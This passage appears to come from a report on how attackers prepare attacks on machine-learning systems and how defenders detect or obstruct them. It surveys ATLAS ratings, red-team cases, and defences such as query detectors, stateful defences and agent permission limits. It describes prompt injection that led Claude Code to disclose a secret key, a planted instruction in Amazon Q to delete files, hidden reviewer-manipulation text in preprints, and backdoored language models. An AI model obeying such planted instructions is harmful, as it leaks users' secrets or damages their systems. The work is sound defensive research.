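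With one attempt on each new case, attacks based on these explanations succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best rival search method. The payloads published with the three benchmarks came closer, averaging 37.0% without any search and doing about as well as the agent's attacks on one of the benchmarks. The defensive result was stronger, as repairs aimed at the conditions named in the explanations cut attack success on one benchmark by 41 points.

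Publishing attacks could still help attackers first, because they can use a released algorithm the same day, while a developer has to retrain, test and deploy a model before users are any safer. *Claudini* released all its discovered attacks and code, arguing that the weaknesses exist anyway and that publication helps people build defences. It also argues that the potential for serious misuse is limited, since the methods need white-box access and are not a dramatic advance on earlier ones.

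The balance between attackers and defenders probably depends on who has the model's parameters. The developer of a closed model can run the loop with full access before release, which outsiders can't do. If the model is openly published, attackers can run the same loop, and already downloaded copies will keep any weakness it reveals.

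## What attackers have been seen to prepare

Researchers prepared nearly all the attacks described so far. The criminals on record have mostly used simpler preparation, such as blurred logos, wigs and bulk uploads. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known case that this is the general pattern, arguing that real attackers rely on simple tactics and knowledge of their trade while research concentrates on algorithms. Of the 88 papers it reviewed from four leading security conferences, 63% tested attacks or defences on images and only 20% experimented on real systems.

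### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Part of the argument comes from Facebook's defences against spam. A post has to get past four layers. The first three check for automated behaviour, illegitimately obtained account access and unusual patterns of activity. Only the last examines the content with the kind of neural network that papers usually attack. A blocked spammer normally can't tell which layer was responsible, and the same post can get different responses at different times. The query-based searches described earlier need many quick requests and a clear answer to each, and Facebook's defences prevent both.

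Apruzzese and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples among real phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022, a security company's image-based detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. These 100 pages used simple tricks, often more than one. For example, 25 restyled the company's name, 23 blurred its logo and 16 left the name out. Phishers have used tricks of this kind against text-recognition software for decades.

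This sample could easily have missed gradient-based attacks. It contained only pages that left the detector uncertain, so the analysts would never have seen a page that made the detector confident in the wrong answer. A well-optimised input can do this, as Carlini and Wagner's attack does with images. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) accept that they can't be certain, because only the attacker knows how a page was made, and they said "We cannot prove it (yet)" when they presented the work at a conference. They also reported there that they had found no gradient-based incident in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures.

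Their remaining evidence comes from a 2021 contest. Entrants had to alter ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded with every page on every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners, two scientists from Kaspersky, had planned to build substitute models by querying the detectors, but dropped the plan because the ranking rewarded low query counts. They relied instead on detailed knowledge of HTML, the code of web pages, and made their last submission on day 42. The third-placed entrant, working alone, had finished by day 12. Researchers usually measure an attack's effort by its query count, and by that measure the winners' attack took less effort than the third-placed entrant's, even though it took longer. The winners spent part of the 42 days waiting to see how their rivals were doing, so the elapsed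 time overstates their work.

The paper quotes an economic explanation from Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos. Writing in 2022, he said that the expensive part for attackers is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious common signature, not optimising an adversarial example. The *Claudini* experiments suggest that coding agents can now do some of that engineering, so the argument from cost has weakened.

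More recent papers repeat the claim without adding observations of attackers. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to systems that look for intruders in network traffic, where outsiders cannot see gradients or easily query the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a real attacker might try random changes and keep the best, instead of using gradients to choose them. Square Attack showed that this can work well against image classifiers. An attacker who computes no gradients may therefore still run an automated search, and the phishing study offers little evidence about whether attackers do.

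### What access outsiders have

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023 about what outsiders could access in their AI systems, rather than looking for attacks. Only 4.1% reported the conditions for white-box evasion, in which outsiders have the model and can submit inputs, while 34.6% reported the conditions for black-box evasion.

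The next table compares the number of queries outsiders could make with the number needed in published black-box attacks. Another 19.1% of respondents did not answer.

| Queries | Respondents who allow this many | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – |
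| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

Most of the attacks needed 100 to 1,000 queries, but few respondents reported query limits in that range. Companies tended to allow either almost no queries or unlimited queries. Newer attacks fit the stricter limits better. Liu and colleagues' label-only method needed a median of 39 queries, so it would often succeed within a limit of 100.

Direct access to training data was also rare, at 6.6%. But 10% of the respondents who kept their data closed had taken more than three quarters of it from public sources, where an outsider might have tampered with it. Almost half of all respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned models that came from someone else. Attackers can poison such a model before a company adopts it or, if the original is public, download it and use it as a substitute for the company's own. Shared pretraining made adversarial inputs transfer better between deepfake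 detectors, so a company that hides its finished model may still be exposed through the model it started from.

Grosse and colleagues did not recruit people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so their survey provides little evidence about prompt injection. It also covers only the forms of access that respondents knew about, so real exposure may be higher.

### What the ATLAS ratings record

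In September 2025, MITRE added maturity ratings to ATLAS, which run from "Feasible" (shown in research) through "Demonstrated" (shown on a realistic system) to "Realized" (used by real attackers). Demonstrations include exercises by red teams, groups that have permission to attack a system to find its weaknesses.

The table shows how MITRE rated the main kinds of preparation in July 2026.

| Preparation | Realized | Demonstrated |
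|---|---|---|
| Altering inputs | Manual Modification | White-Box Optimization, Black-Box Optimization, Black-Box Transfer |
| Obtaining or altering models | Embed Malware | Create Proxy AI Model, Poison AI Model |
| Altering training data | Training Data Poisoning | – |
| Writing text for a language model | LLM Prompt Crafting | Retrieval Content Crafting |
| Testing | – | Verify Attack |

The pattern fits the claim about gradients, since every method of altering inputs by optimisation is rated only Demonstrated. However, a rating reflects the strongest evidence on file and does not measure how often attackers use a method, so a single incident is enough for a rating of Realized.

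The labels can also overstate or understate what attackers have been seen to do. MITRE rates the technique of obtaining existing attack software as Realized, and its description names research libraries such as CleverHans, which can compute gradients. But in two of the criminal cases filed under it, the software was a program that rewrites executable files in one and an app that animates photographs in the other. Verify Attack, by contrast, is rated only Demonstrated, even though LLM Prompt Crafting, which can include retrying a prompt until it works, is rated Realized. Similarly, copying a model by querying it is rated Realized when the aim is theft, as in the distillation campaigns, but Demonstrated when the aim is to prepare an attack.

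A Demonstrated rating also doesn't mean that criminals have never used a technique. They may work offline, victims seldom report attacks, and an altered file doesn't reveal how it was altered. If criminals had carried out 100 gradient-based attacks, and each had an independent 1% chance of being recognised and made public, there would be a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of them appeared in the public record. If each attack had a 5% chance instead, that would fall to 0.6%. Nobody knows how likely such attacks are to be recognised and made public, so the absence of recorded cases is only weak evidence that they don't happen.

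### Red-team exercises and crimes

ATLAS also contains case studies that break each attack into steps. In one exercise, a Microsoft red team attacked an internal service on Azure, the company's cloud platform:

1. The team gathered information about the target model.
2. It entered the network through a valid account and found the model file and training data.
3. It copied both out of the network.
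4. It computed adversarial examples offline on the stolen model.
5. It submitted them to an exposed interface to check that they worked on the production system.
6. It used them in the attack.

Only steps 4 and 5 fall under AI Attack Staging. By stealing the model, the team avoided relying on transfer, but it first had to carry out an ordinary intrusion, and an intruder with that much access may have easier ways to profit. In one real campaign that suggests this, attackers exploited exposed servers running Ray, a framework for AI workloads, for at least seven months. Some of the servers held production work from several organisations, so the attackers could reach models and data. According to MITRE, researchers from the security company Oligo found evidence of cryptocurrency mining on the servers.

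Another exercise used the same attack as the toy spam filter example, but against a real product, Proofpoint's email protection. Researchers noticed that the product left its scores in message headers. They sent many emails through it, trained a substitute model on the scores and used it to find words that raised or lowered them. They then wrote malicious emails that the real system scored favourably.

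In one fraud against face verification, criminals bought personal details and high-definition face photographs on a black market, then registered accounts in a tax system under the victims' names. They animated the photographs with ready-made software and submitted the video to the face-recognition service as if it came from a phone's camera. Once verified, they used the tax system to send fraudulent invoices.

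The other fraudster worked alone and filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California between October 2020 and December 2021. He obtained forged driving licences that combined stolen identities with photographs of himself in wigs. When the verification company ID.me asked for a selfie, he put on the matching wig. Dozens of claims succeeded, and he received at least $3.4 million. In May 2023 a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

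MITRE files both cases under Evade AI Model, but in the second case the face matcher was right that the selfie and the licence showed the same man. The system failed because it accepted a forged licence. A more robust face-recognition model would not have stopped him, which supports the argument in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that researchers should study whole systems.

Two cases of training-data poisoning were just as simple. In one, someone used a freely available program to make many variants of a ransomware sample and uploaded them to a platform whose files security companies use to train their detectors. Several companies began to classify the variants as ransomware, although most of the variants would not run. Files used to poison a detector don't have to work, so this attacker avoided the hardest constraint on altering software to evade one, which is that it must still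 run. In the other case, users coordinated to feed racist and offensive language to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from its conversations. They did this partly through a command that made Tay repeat whatever they wrote. Tay then began to use such language unprompted with other people.

### Planted instructions and planted claims

MITRE rates direct prompt injection as Realized and indirect injection as only Demonstrated. Its case studies of indirect injection against Bing Chat, ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot are all exercises. In a newer exercise, Microsoft's security researchers planted instructions in GitHub content that Anthropic's Claude Code was processing automatically, and the agent disclosed a secret key in their test set-up. Microsoft reported the weakness on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May.

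People outside security research have planted instructions too. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 research preprints, whose lead authors came from 14 institutions, contained hidden text telling AI reviewers to judge the papers favourably. At least one author defended the text as a trap for reviewers who let AI do their work. The report showed that the authors had prepared and published the payloads, but not that any reviewer's software had followed them. The number of successful injections of this kind could therefore be anywhere from zero to the number of instructions planted.

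Attackers can plant false claims for chatbots to repeat without writing any instructions to the model. The Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material, has few human readers for the amount it publishes, and some researchers suspect that it is meant to influence search engines and chatbots. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers.

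A later study by Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in 2025, found that chatbots repeated disinformation much less often, in 5% of answers, and referred to Pravda sites in 8%. The researchers attributed this mainly to a shortage of reliable material on obscure subjects. This fits how retrieval works, since a planted passage on an obscure subject has few genuine sources to compete with it in search results. The two studies used different questions, so neither study's figures describe chatbots' answers in general. Neither study separated text the models had learned in training from text they found by searching, so the Pravda network is not a confirmed case of poisoned training data.

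### Poisoned tools and models on public hubs

The evidence of harm is stronger for software that people install. MITRE cites a report by the security company Koi on a malicious server that stole users' emails. The server was built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to tools. Koi called it the first such case in the wild. A tool that handles email can copy it with ordinary code, so the theft didn't depend on misleading a model.

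A case involving Amazon's coding assistant, Q, came closer to prompt injection. In July 2025 an intruder added code instructing the assistant to delete files and cloud resources, and Amazon included it in an official release. The payload reached customers' machines but did no damage. Amazon said an error in the added code had prevented it from running.

For models on public hubs, Embed Malware, which hides harmful code in a model file, is rated Realized, while Poison AI Model, which changes the model's behaviour, is rated Demonstrated. Criminals have good reason to prefer malware because it can run as soon as a victim loads the file, whereas a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears. Poisoned behaviour is also harder to notice, so more cases of it may be missing from the public record.

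The PoisonGPT exercise of 2023 shows how hard it might be to notice that a model has been tampered with. Researchers at Mithril Security edited an open language model so that it named the wrong first man on the Moon. Its accuracy on a standard benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1%. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, under the original's name with one letter missing. Hugging Face disabled the copy after the researchers disclosed the exercise.

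Chatbots sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and an attacker could publish malware under one of the invented names. To measure how many people this might reach, researchers in another exercise published an empty package under such a name. They recorded more than 30,000 downloads, although automated systems may account for some of them.

### Artists who alter their own pictures

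The most widespread known use of gradient-based perturbation outside research is probably by artists who don't want AI companies to train on their work. Glaze and Nightshade, free programs from Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago, make small changes to a picture so that an image encoder represents it as something else, much as feature collision does in Poison Frogs. Glaze disguises the artist's style, so that a model trained on the pictures learns to imitate a different one. Nightshade disguises the subject, so that a model trained on enough altered pictures of dogs may draw something else when asked for a dog.

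In the Nightshade experiments, fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt how Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator, drew a single subject. There is no public evidence that Nightshade has damaged a commercial model. In 2025 other researchers presented LightShed, which detected Nightshade's changes with 99.98% accuracy in tests and could largely undo them.

The artists have different aims from an intruder, and they alter only their own work without entering anyone's system. The changes affect a model only if a developer trains on the pictures. Nightshade's creators describe it as a way to make training without permission more expensive. The altered pictures still poison the model, and someone who generates pictures with it would get wrong results even if they hadn't copied anyone's work.

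These programs also show that people don't need expertise to use gradient methods. An artist can run the optimisation on a home computer without knowing what a gradient is, because the researchers have already done the engineering that Berlin identified as the expensive part. Criminals could use similarly packaged tools if simpler tricks stopped working.

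## Detecting and obstructing the preparation

MITRE's July 2026 version of ATLAS lists 37 mitigations and links each to the techniques it can hinder. The advice depends heavily on whether the attacker has to contact the target. MITRE recommends query limits and less detailed outputs against an attacker who searches for an adversarial example by querying the target. It doesn't link either measure to adversarial examples made on a substitute model. Its recommendations for those include training a more robust model and cleaning the input.

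ATLAS gives no figures for how well these measures work, so those have to come from experiments. Most of these experiments use a fixed set of attacks, and defences that pass these tests often fail against attacks tailored to them.

### Making a substitute harder to build

The simplest way to obstruct preparation is to publish less, and MITRE advises companies to limit what they release about the data, designs and trained models they use in production. *PRADA* (2018), a study of how to copy models and detect copying, measured how much less often attacks succeed when the attacker guesses a model's design wrong. The researchers paired digit classifiers of five designs with substitutes of the same five designs. In 19 of the 20 mismatched pairs, adversarial examples transferred less often than between matching designs, and in 11 of them the rate fell by more than half.

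Keeping a model's design secret protects a company less if it fine-tunes a public model, because an attacker may guess which one. Secrecy also does not stop attacks like the one by Jia and colleagues, which needed only open image encoders.

A service can also withhold probabilities and return only labels. This stops an attacker from solving directly for a simple model's weights, but it matters less when the attacker trains a neural network to imitate the model. In *PRADA*'s tests, substitutes trained on labels alone agreed with the target almost as often as those trained on probabilities, with a gap of at most 3 percentage points. The effect on the resulting attacks was larger. With substitutes trained on 500 digit images, 48% of adversarial examples fooled the target when the training used only labels, compared with 65% when it used probabilities. Honest customers also lose the probabilities,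 which some need, for example, to send doubtful cases to a person.

Query limits slow down model copying. A limit of 100 queries a day would stretch Papernot and colleagues' 6,400-query attack to 64 days, but an attacker with 64 accounts could finish in one day. MITRE therefore recommends watching for account rotation as well.

### Recognising the queries of a copier

The detector in *PRADA* measures the distance from each of a client's queries to the client's nearest earlier query that received the same label. An ordinary customer's distances roughly follow a bell curve, but an attacker who makes each new image by moving an old one a fixed step produces many distances of nearly the same size. Once a client has sent about 100 queries, the detector scores how closely the distances fit a bell curve, from 0 to 1, and raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold.

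On a digit classifier, the detector caught Papernot and colleagues' attack after 120 queries, 20 after the attacker ran out of real images and started sending synthetic ones. It raised no false alarms. The substitute's agreement score was only 40% when the synthetic queries began, compared with 95% after 102,400 queries. But a better-tuned attack had already reached 83% with the same number of real images, so an alarm at that point would have come too late to prevent a fairly close copy.

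The detector did worse on traffic signs. It missed one attack that took such large steps that its distances looked normal. A stricter threshold caught the attack after 440 queries but also produced many false alarms when the researchers simulated a car photographing the same sign repeatedly as it approached.

An attacker who knows the method can send dummy queries to restore the bell curve. Hiding 1,600 useful queries to the digit classifier would take an estimated 14,274 dummies, and the other cases would take roughly three to ten for each useful query. These are lower bounds, because the researchers calculated which distances the dummies would need without constructing the images. *FDINet* (2023), which describes a later detector, reports that evading it takes 2.5 to 5.8 extra queries for each useful one.

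An attacker may find it easier to use several accounts. Spreading 6,400 queries over 65 accounts would put fewer than 100 on each, so the detector would never have enough data to run its test. *MalProtect* (2023) raises the same objection to defences that track individual accounts. Pooling all customers' queries would close this loophole, but it would mix the attacker's distances with everyone else's.

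### Does it help to hide the defence?

A developer who has hardened a model must decide whether to disclose it. Fenaux and colleagues treated this decision as a game. The defender deploys an ordinary or a hardened model, the attacker prepares images on an ordinary or a hardened substitute, and the attacker's payoff is the target's error rate. The table gives the payoffs for one strong transfer attack on ImageNet.

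| Attacker's substitute | Ordinary target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Hardened | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who announces the choice should pick the hardened model. The attacker then uses a hardened substitute, and the error rate is 36.41%. A defender who keeps the choice secret can do slightly better by deploying the ordinary model 21.53% of the time, at random. The attacker's two options then give the same result:

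0.2153 × 58.16 + 0.7847 × 30.01 = 0.2153 × 34.84 + 0.7847 × 36.41 = 36.07.

Secrecy therefore saves 0.34 percentage points. Across nine attacks and two image sets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, it helped in 11 of 18 cases, by at most 1.04 points. When the attacker could choose the best of the nine attacks, secrecy saved 0.18 points on ImageNet and nothing on CIFAR-10.

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can be at odds with security. Their results support this, but the harm from openness is tiny compared with the benefit of hardening, which lowers the error rate from 58.16% to 36.41% even when the attacker knows about it. Their game also covers only one fact about the model. Revealing the model's design or pretraining could do far more harm, since transfer between Mamede and colleagues' deepfake detectors rose by 9 to 22 points when the detectors had either one in common.

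### Remembering earlier queries

An attacker who searches for an adversarial example by querying the target model has to send many slightly different versions of the same picture. In the attacks studied in *Blacklight* (2020), consecutive queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary photographs. A service can therefore store past queries and reject new ones that nearly duplicate them, which is called a stateful defence.

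Comparing whole pictures takes too long. According to *Blacklight*, checking one image against a million others took 23 minutes. Its system stores a short fingerprint of each image instead:

1. It rounds the pixel values, so that very small changes disappear.
2. It lays the values out in a row and takes every run of, for example, 20 neighbours. A small colour image with 3,072 values has 3,053 such runs.
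3. It combines each run with a secret number, computes a hash of the result and keeps the 50 largest hashes.
4. It flags a new image if enough of its hashes, say more than 25, match those of a stored image.

Changing one value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so on average it changes fewer than one of the 50 stored hashes. The secret number stops attackers from calculating the fingerprints themselves. The store covers all accounts, so attackers gain no advantage by opening new ones.

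*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that stateful defences have cut the success of leading query attacks to as low as 0%. They do worse against attackers who adapt. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) explains that an attacker can adjust the search to keep the similarity between queries below the detection threshold, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* reports evading Blacklight with a modified Boundary Attack. The store of past queries is also finite. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) notes that Blacklight's design assumes a reset about once a day, so an attacker could spread the search over several days.

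A stateful defence can also catch some of the testing that follows offline work. If an attacker uses a substitute model to make ten versions of one picture and submits them in turn, the service may reject the second as a near-duplicate of the first. If each candidate starts from a different picture, the defence has no near-duplicates to detect.

### Why rare false alarms add up

A detector that seldom makes mistakes can still raise far more false alarms than genuine ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million queries a day and checks them in groups of 50, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per group. It would check 200,000 groups and raise 200 false alarms a day. If two people a day are copying the model and the detector catches both, 2 of about 202 alarms, or 1%, are genuine.

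Small experiments can't rule this out. The digit-classifier test in *PRADA* had no false alarms in 1,800 groups of 50 queries. Even if the groups were independent, that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.17%, which would mean more than 300 false alarms a day in this example.

The more stored images each query is compared with, the lower the false-match rate per comparison must be. With a million stored images, limiting false alarms to one query in a thousand requires that random pairs of innocent images match only about once in a billion comparisons. Real traffic also includes very similar innocent images, such as successive stills from a security camera, which random pairs of photographs don't represent.

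The right response to an alarm depends on these numbers. In the example above, banning an account after one alarm would mostly punish honest customers. *Blacklight* recommends rejecting the flagged query and leaving the account open, so that a customer loses only one answer to a false alarm. This works only if the service catches most of the attacker's queries, because the attacker continues the search with the rest.

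### Checking and filtering training data

Checksums, such as the hashes published with some image datasets, can't reveal poison that was in a file from the start. MITRE recommends keeping a record of where each dataset came from and how people changed it. A developer who later learns that a source was compromised can use these records to find out which models used it, though the records don't detect poison either.

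Filtering is meant to remove the poison before training. In the earlier threshold example, a filter that discards first-class points above 8 would remove all ten poisoned points at 21. But an attacker who knows the limit can still succeed by adding fifteen points at 8 instead of ten at 21. This raises the first class's mean from 0 to 120/115 = 1.04, just past the 1 needed to misclassify the input at 5.5.

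Real filters have the same weakness, and some poisons contain nothing for a filter to find. Gradient-matching images carry correct labels, and the number lists used in subliminal learning look like any others. The web-text filters in Graf and colleagues' test removed nearly as many pages with original comments as pages with planted ones, so they were hardly detecting the poison.

### A vote with a guarantee

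Some defences limit the effect of poisoned data without identifying it. Deep Partition Aggregation, which Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published in 2021, is one of the training-time methods that Li and colleagues list. The developer assigns each training example to one of k separate groups by its hash, trains a model on each group and classifies each input by a vote of the k models.

An added example enters only one group, so it can change at most one vote. If that vote moves from the leading answer to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by two. With n₁ votes for the leading answer and n₂ for the runner-up, and ignoring ties, the result therefore can't change as long as the number of poisoned examples is less than

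(n₁ − n₂) / 2.

Suppose 70 of 100 models label a picture "stop sign", 25 label it "speed limit" and 5 choose something else. In the worst case, each poisoned example switches one vote from "stop sign" to "speed limit". After 22 such examples the count is 48 to 47, so the answer is still "stop sign", but a 23rd could reverse it. No filter can offer this guarantee, which holds however cleverly the attacker designed the examples.

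The drawback is that each model learns from only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images when the task was recognizing handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, where each model needs more examples to learn the task.

The method looks impractical for large language models. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, and guaranteeing an answer against that many would require a lead of more than 500 votes. A developer would need at least 501 models, each trained on about 0.2% of the text, and they would all have to agree.

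### Looking for backdoors in a finished model

Someone who downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data, so they have to examine the model itself. Ordinary benchmarks are little help for finding a backdoor, since the backdoored models built by Pallakonda and colleagues scored almost the same as the originals.

For image classifiers, Neural Cleanse (2019) tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger. For each label, the defender uses gradients to find the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to every clean image. For most labels the patch has to be large. If a single bright pixel is enough for one label, as in the digit classifiers of *BadNets*, that label probably has a backdoor. The test works less well for large or spread-out triggers, because their size doesn't set them apart from the patches found for other labels.

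A language model has no short list of output labels for a scanner to test. In February 2026, Blake Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft described a scanner for open-weight models in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce pieces of its training data. It then tests fragments of that text for the unusual outputs and internal attention patterns that triggers cause. Its users don't need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour beforehand.

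This approach suits backdoors with a fixed trigger phrase. Backdoors activated by a dialect, a subject or the format of an answer may leave no phrase to recover.

### Hardening the model

Monitoring can't catch an adversarial example while an attacker prepares it offline, but the defender can make the model less sensitive to such inputs. Adversarial training does this by solving

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ].

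At each training step, the developer attacks the current model with a few steps of PGD and trains it on the resulting inputs. With seven attack steps, this takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

Image classifiers have slowly but substantially improved at resisting adversarial inputs. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues designed in 2017 kept 44% accuracy under AutoAttack when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% under the same limit, a record at the time on RobustBench, the public ranking of hardened models. They predicted that larger models and more data would raise accuracy to about 90% at most. Their small test suggested that people have a similar limit, because some of the altered images no longer show what their labels describe.

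Hardened models make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary models do. The RobustBench models that Fenaux and colleagues tested averaged 87.7% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 94.0% for ordinary models. On ImageNet the averages were 71.7% and 75.8%. The two groups differ in design as well as training, so these gaps only approximate how much accuracy is lost through hardening.

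In tests on CIFAR-10, the strongest transfer attack made ordinary models misclassify 98.4% of images, while the strongest against hardened models reached 29.5%. If all errors were equally harmful, these figures would justify hardening once more than about 8% of inputs were adversarial. Few services face that many attacks, so hardening is usually justified only if a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

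Models that read images and write text are even more difficult to harden. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that adversarial training of a model with a standard image encoder made it worse on both clean and attacked images. The training helped only when they started with an encoder that was already robust, adding 4.3% to accuracy on questions about attacked images.

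### Cleaning the input

Purification means processing every input before the model receives it, to try to destroy any adversarial change. It requires no retraining. Jia and colleagues tested six purification methods against their attack on six commercial models, using 100 pairs of images for each model.

| Processing | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression | 80.3% |
| Fewer brightness levels | 77.8% |
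| Smoothing that preserves edges | 73.7% |
| Compression by a neural network | 61.8% |
| Median filter | 60.5% |
| Reconstruction by a neural network | 58.7% |

The average with a defence is 68.8%. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, did nearly as well as the best neural network. Most of the attacks still worked against both, even though Jia and colleagues had not tailored them to any of the six methods.

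Malik and colleagues got much better results by randomly changing the image at the time of use. This raised an unhardened model's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of a hardened one. Their attacker had computed the image using the model's own parameters, without knowing about the random changes, and images fitted so closely tend to stop working when altered slightly. Jia and colleagues' images had to work on unfamiliar models, so the attack had already averaged over altered copies of the image.

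An attacker who learns about the random changes can include them in the optimisation, as expectation over transformation includes changes in camera angle. MITRE therefore advises testing purification against attackers who account for it.

Using several different checks can also help, because an input prepared to fool one may not fool the others. According to MITRE, the altered logos on the phishing pages described earlier got past the model that compares brand images, but other parts of the detection system flagged the sites.

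### Limiting what an agent may do

Developers can restrict an agent's actions so that a prompt-injection payload does little even when the model follows it. MITRE recommends limiting tool use once untrusted text has entered the model's context. The system can then block automatic tool calls or ask the user to confirm them, and MITRE suggests always asking for confirmation before actions with serious consequences.

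Better-written payloads don't weaken a rule that ordinary code enforces. If the software blocks payments after the agent has read a stranger's email, no wording in that email can get money sent unless the rule has a flaw.

The main objection is the loss of usefulness, since people often want an agent to read something and then act on it. A more selective design can preserve much of that usefulness. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, describes a system in which one model writes a plan from the user's request alone, before the system reads any untrusted text. Ordinary code then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks actions that break the security rules. The system completed 77% of tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

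People who see many confirmation requests may start approving them without reading. MITRE suggests matching the amount of human review to the consequences of the action.

Permission limits also fail to stop some attacks. A planted falsehood can mislead the user without any tool call, and a payload may use only actions the agent is allowed to take, such as marking an email as read.
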